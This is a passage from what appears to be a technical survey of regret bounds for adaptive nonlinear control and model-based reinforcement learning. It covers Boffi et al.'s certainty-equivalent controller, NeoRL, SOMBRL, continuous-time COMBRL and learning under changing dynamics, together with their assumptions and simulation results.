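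The LQR bound holds without resets, but its proof relies on linear dynamics. For nonlinear systems above Guo's growth threshold, no controller can guarantee even a bounded state. Regret bounds for nonlinear systems on one trajectory therefore assume some form of stability.

### Cancelling a bounded unknown

Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, studied systems of the form

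x' = f(x) + B(x)(u − Y(x)α) + w.

The learner knows the functions f, B and Y and a bound on the size of the parameter vector α, but not α itself. Control engineers call this matched uncertainty because the input can cancel the unknown term exactly. In the driving example, f could describe the car on a flat road under a steering rule that works there, and Y(x)α could describe the sideways push from a camber, if the driver knows the camber's shape but not its strength.

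The controller is certainty equivalent: it applies u = Y(x)α̂, where α̂ is the current estimate of α, without optimism or probing noise. Regret is the expected sum of ‖x‖² minus the same sum for an oracle that knows α and cancels the Y(x)α term completely.

This oracle is not the best possible controller. Suppose that near the centre line the known dynamics take the car from x to 0.5x, and the unknown term adds −0.3x. The oracle cancels this helpful push, which leaves x' = 0.5x + w and an average cost of 1.33σ². Leaving the push in place would give x' = 0.2x + w and an average cost of 1.04σ².

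For the noiseless case, Boffi and colleagues assume that the learner knows a strongly convex Lyapunov function V for the known part of the system, with V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − ρ‖x‖² for some ρ > 0. After each step, the learner adjusts α̂ in the direction that would have lowered V at the state just reached. If B and Y are bounded and f and the slope of V grow at most in proportion to ‖x‖, total regret stays below a constant that does not depend on T.

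With noise, the learner's and the oracle's costs both grow in proportion to T, so the proof has to compare their trajectories directly. It no longer needs a known Lyapunov function, but it does need incremental stability, which means that two copies of the known system that receive the same noise must approach each other at a geometric rate, whatever the noise. Under the dynamics 0.5x, for example, a single prediction error of 10 centimetres puts the learner's car 10 centimetres from the oracle's, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, and these gaps add up to 20 centimetres.

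Let e_t be the prediction error at step t. Since both states stay within some limit, the difference between their squares is at most a constant times the distance between them, and

Regret(T) ≤ constant · Σ ‖e_t‖ ≤ constant · √T · √(Σ ‖e_t‖²).

Online gradient descent keeps the expected sum of squared errors to order √T, which gives regret of order T^(3/4). The online Newton method, which is close to recursive least squares, keeps the sum to order log T, which lowers the regret to order √(T log T). If the input takes effect only after a delay of k steps and Y does not depend on the state, the bound grows by a factor of about k.

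The states stay bounded because Y and B are bounded and the known part of the dynamics is stable. However wrong the estimate is, the uncancelled term never exceeds a fixed size, so it cannot destabilize the system. The boundedness condition excludes Guo's system, where the feature x^b grows without limit. *On the Regret of Recursive Methods for Discrete-Time Adaptive Control* (2024) studies the same kind of system and also assumes bounded features.

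Boffi and colleagues tested their noise-free method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They designed the controller and its Lyapunov function for masses less than half the true ones. All 500 trajectories diverged without adaptation. When the controller adapted using 400 random features, about 80% of trajectories had an average cost below 1, and about 60% had an average cost below 0.1.

### NeoRL

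*NEORL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the input can cancel the unknown part, and compares the learner with the best controller in a given set. The entire function f in x' = f(x, u) + w is unknown, except that it fits a kernel model with bounded norm. According to the paper's review of earlier work, the closest previous result (Lale and colleagues, 2021) had regret of order T^(2/3) relative to a planner that knows the dynamics, and needed inputs known in advance to excite every feature.

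NeoRL applies the optimistic rule to the long-run average cost. Like UCRL2, it divides the trajectory into phases without restarting the system. At the start of each phase, the learner makes a new optimistic choice of controller and model. It applies that controller until

Σ log(1 + s(z)²/σ²) > log 2,

where the sum runs over the steps of the phase and the state variables, and s(z) is the model's uncertainty at the start of the phase. The rule corresponds to the doubling of det V_t in the 2011 algorithm, and it limits the number of phases to order γ, the information gain of T observations.

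Each phase must also last at least H₀ steps, because frequent switching between stabilising controllers can destabilise a system. Sukhija and colleagues assume that every controller in the set has a Lyapunov function V with

E[V(x')] ≤ r·V(x) + C

on the true system, for shared constants r < 1 and C. They call this bounded energy. For a car with closed loop 0.5x, noise of variance 1 and V(x) = |x|, it holds with r = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Different controllers can have different functions V, so a switch may raise the energy, by a factor of at most κ. The phase has to be long enough to undo this, which requires H₀ > log κ / log(1/r). With κ = 4 and r = 0.9, that is 14 steps.

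The remaining assumptions are that the dynamics and controllers are continuous, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is at most a constant times 1 + V(x), and the kernel is bounded. The functions V must also be uniformly continuous and grow without limit as the state does. As with LC3, the optimistic search requires a planning oracle. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order γ√T, which is sublinear for the same kernels as in the episodic setting.

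### How the proof replaces restarts

On one trajectory, a controller's average cost may not exist, or it may depend on where the system starts. Sukhija and colleagues therefore first prove that every closed loop is ergodic, which means that it settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Under the drift condition, the state keeps returning to a bounded region. From any point there, Gaussian noise can carry the state anywhere, so the next-state distributions from any two points in the region overlap. Because of this overlap, each return reduces the influence of the initial state by a fixed fraction.

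The bias is the expected extra total cost of starting at x rather than from the long-run distribution. It plays the role that xᵀPx plays in LQR. Ergodicity ensures that the bias is at most a constant times 1 + V(x).

The planner uses the optimistic model, so that model must be stable too. Because the kernel is bounded, every model in the initial confidence set predicts a next state within a fixed distance of the real one. V is uniformly continuous, so these models also satisfy the drift condition, with the same r and a larger C. NeoRL keeps its later confidence sets inside the initial one to preserve this property. The 2011 proof relies on counting exceptional steps instead, because the predictions of two linear models move further apart as the state grows.

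The rest of the proof follows the one for LQR, with the bias in place of xᵀPx. Changes of controller add a bounded amount per phase, for a total of order γ. The proof uses LC3's Gaussian-noise argument to bound the total effect of the prediction errors by order √β·√(γT). Since β is of order γ, regret is of order γ√T.

This bound lacks the factor exponential in H found in H-UCRL's bound, but its constant can still be enormous. The constant contains the reciprocal of the guaranteed overlap, which is 2⁻ⁿ·exp(−M²/σ²) in the proof. Here n is the number of state variables, and M is the greatest distance from zero that the next state can have, before noise is added, when the current state is in the bounded region. For the car with closed loop 0.5x and V(x) = |x|, the overlap is about 4%. For a closed loop of 0.9x, it is about 10⁻⁹⁰, even though that car halves any deviation in about seven seconds.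 LC3's bound depends only logarithmically on the noise level.

### Does the theorem contain the LQR bound?

The NeoRL theorem does not include LQR as a special case, even for the one-dimensional car, although LQR dynamics fit a linear kernel and can be learned on a single trajectory with √T regret.

The main obstacle is the assumption that the kernel is bounded. Together with a bound on the norm of f, it implies that f is bounded, but ax + bu is unbounded. Restricting the state to a bounded region would make the linear kernel bounded, but Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of any such region.

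Sukhija and colleagues suggest applying the kernel model to the change in the state, so that x' = x + f(x, u) + w. They note that a bounded f then describes many real systems. But on an unbounded state space this form contradicts their own drift condition. If f is bounded, the state moves by a limited amount per step on average, so V falls by at most some number m on average:

V(x) − m ≤ E[V(x')] ≤ r·V(x) + C.

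Rearranging gives V(x) ≤ (m + C)/(1 − r) for every x, although V must grow without limit.

| Form, with f bounded | What it implies for the car | Drift condition on an unbounded space |
|---|---|---|
| x' = f + w | It returns from any distance to near the centre line in one step, apart from noise | holds for every controller |
| x' = x + f + w | It moves by a limited amount per step | fails for every controller |

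In the form x' = f + w, the stability assumption is redundant because a bounded f already ensures it. If f is at most 2 metres, a car 100 metres from the road will be within 2 metres of the centre line one second later, apart from any displacement caused by wind.

A form between these two is more realistic. If x' = 0.5x + f(x, u) + w, with the factor 0.5 known and f bounded, two candidate models still make predictions that differ by a bounded amount, and the known part still pulls the state back toward the origin in proportion to its distance. The proof should carry over with few changes. The unknown part is a bounded correction to a known stable system, much as in the work of Boffi and colleagues. LQR remains excluded, since an error of 0.1 in the coefficient a changes the prediction by 0.1x, which grows without bound as x grows.

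The theorem also excludes quadratic costs on an unbounded space, although it allows a cost of |x|. The cost may grow no faster than V, which is uniformly continuous and therefore grows at most linearly in ‖x‖. For bounded f this restriction looks like an artefact of the proof, because the state is a bounded quantity plus Gaussian noise, so its square has a finite mean.

Requiring every controller in the set to be stabilising is also a strong assumption. The 2011 theorem for LQR does not need it, and its learner may try gains that destabilise the real system for a while. Sukhija and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is easier to check: inputs are bounded, f is uniformly continuous, and at least one controller satisfies the drift condition. Switching to any other controller then changes the next state by at most a fixed distance, which raises C but leaves r unchanged.

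The same argument applies to a controller that does nothing, so the easier condition can hold only if the system satisfies the drift condition without control. The easier condition therefore excludes the car with a = 1 on an unbounded road and every unstable car. A set of controllers that trigger a reset whenever the state leaves a safe region also satisfies the easier condition, but then the system has resets.

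### NeoRL in simulation

Sukhija and colleagues tested a simplified NeoRL on seven simulated systems that they never reset during learning. The algorithm updated its model after a fixed number of steps, planned 20 to 50 steps ahead, and used H-UCRL's imagined controls to choose a model optimistically. One test used a Gaussian process as the dynamics model, and the others used an ensemble of ten neural networks.

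NeoRL reached the best average cost on all seven systems within about 1,000 steps, in ten runs on each. A planner that used only the mean prediction was unstable on two systems and failed on two others, the pendulum and Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The cost in Mountain Car is 100 per step until the car reaches its goal, so it does not reflect progress along the way. A version of Thompson sampling and a planner that averaged over the ensemble also failed on Mountain Car.

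Four of the systems have bounded states, but the other three (a race car, a swimmer with 28 state variables and a soft robotic arm with 58) do not. Sukhija and colleagues believe that frequent replanning helped stabilise these three. That explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not cover it.

### A bonus instead of a search

Imagined controls become a burden when the state is large. A simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 inputs has 88 controls for the planner to choose at each step. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid them by planning with the mean model μ and adding a bonus to the reward, as IR-LQR does for linear systems. In episodes, the learner maximises the expected sum of

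r(x, u) + λ·‖s(x, u)‖,

where r is now the reward, s the model's uncertainty and λ a weight.

They prove that, with high probability, a λ of order √γ makes this sum at least as high as the true expected reward for every controller at once, so maximising it is optimistic. The bounded kernel limits the bonus per step, whereas in the linear case a planner could sometimes collect an unlimited bonus by letting the state grow.

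For bounded rewards, Gaussian noise and a kernel model, the regret bound over N episodes is of order γ^(3/2)·√N, which is worse than LC3's by a factor of √γ. The extra factor arises because the planner predicts the bonus with the same imperfect model as the reward, and errors in the predicted bonus are multiplied by λ. For a Matérn kernel, the bound is sublinear only if the smoothness ν exceeds d, while LC3's requires only ν > d/2. With six state variables and two inputs, d is 8, so ν must exceed 8 instead of 4.

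On a single trajectory, SOMBRL's bound is of order γ^(3/2)·√T under the same assumptions as NeoRL's. SOMBRL makes planning easier but, because it needs the same assumptions, does not extend the theory to more systems. The learner updates its model and controller when the total uncertainty in the current phase exceeds a fixed constant. For discounted rewards, the same rate holds with episodes whose length grows like log N, except that the information gain is slightly larger.

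Sukhija and colleagues used Gaussian process models to compare SOMBRL with earlier optimistic methods on the pendulum and Mountain Car, both in episodes and on one trajectory. SOMBRL performed best in both settings, and H-UCRL needed about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL. The researchers suspect that H-UCRL and NeoRL performed worse because their planners face a harder search problem and solve it only approximately.

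The larger experiments all used episodes. SOMBRL learned to control the humanoid, and it scored points on Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards, while the same learner without the bonus never did. On a real radio-controlled car, it learned a parking manoeuvre that included a drift in 20 episodes. When the reward was sparse, the learner without the bonus succeeded in only one of five attempts and learned to stay still in the others. The weight λ was chosen by tuning rather than taken from the theorem.

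### Continuous time

A learner that controls a continuous-time system also has to decide when to measure it. *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) adapts SOMBRL to systems that follow a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u). Its learner, COMBRL, fits a model to noisy measurements of dx/dt and adds the same kind of bonus as SOMBRL.

The algorithm's regret over N episodes is of order √(I³N), where I is the largest possible total of squared uncertainty integrated along each trajectory. The integral includes the times between measurements, so a fixed number of measurements per episode is not enough to keep I small. With n equally spaced measurements in episode n, I is of order γ + log N, and 100 episodes require 5,050 measurements. The bound assumes Lipschitz dynamics, reward, controllers and uncertainty, and a valid confidence band.

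In simulation, COMBRL did at least as well as an earlier method that searches over models, in about a third of the computing time. A version that explored using only uncertainty, without the reward, learned models that worked better on new tasks in all seven environments tested. COMBRL still restarts the system after every episode.

### Dynamics that change

All the bounds so far assume fixed dynamics, but tyres wear and batteries run down. A learner that keeps all its data then averages over dynamics that no longer exist. Its uncertainty keeps shrinking because the formula for s counts every observation regardless of age, so the true dynamics can drift out of the confidence band unnoticed.

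Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, let the dynamics change between episodes by a total of at most P, measured in the kernel norm. Regret now compares each episode with the best controller for that episode's dynamics. Their learner uses the SOMBRL bonus but either empties its memory every p episodes or keeps only the last p. Regret is at most of order

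N·√(γ³/p) + γ·p^(3/2)·P,

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the information gain of p episodes. A longer memory reduces the first term, which comes from limited data, and increases the second, which comes from outdated data. If the learner keeps everything, p = N and the second term exceeds N for any fixed P > 0, so the guarantee is lost.

Iten and colleagues choose p of order √N, up to a factor in γ. When γ grows only logarithmically, this gives a regret of order (1 + P)·N^(3/4), which is sublinear if P grows more slowly than N^(1/4). A learner that knew P in advance could do better with p near √(N/P). Both terms would then be about N^(3/4)·P^(1/4), which is sublinear whenever P grows more slowly than N. Over 10,000 episodes, this learner would keep 100 episodes if P = 1 and 10 if P = 100.

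Starting at episode 10 of one test with a simulated pendulum, the maximum torque fell towards half its original value. SOMBRL's regret then grew linearly, while both forgetting methods adapted. On the radio-controlled car, the maximum throttle started to fall at episode 14, which gradually made it impossible to drift into the parking space. After 30 episodes, the learner that emptied its memory could still park, but SOMBRL could not. Iten and colleagues leave open how to learn changing dynamics on one trajectory without restarts.
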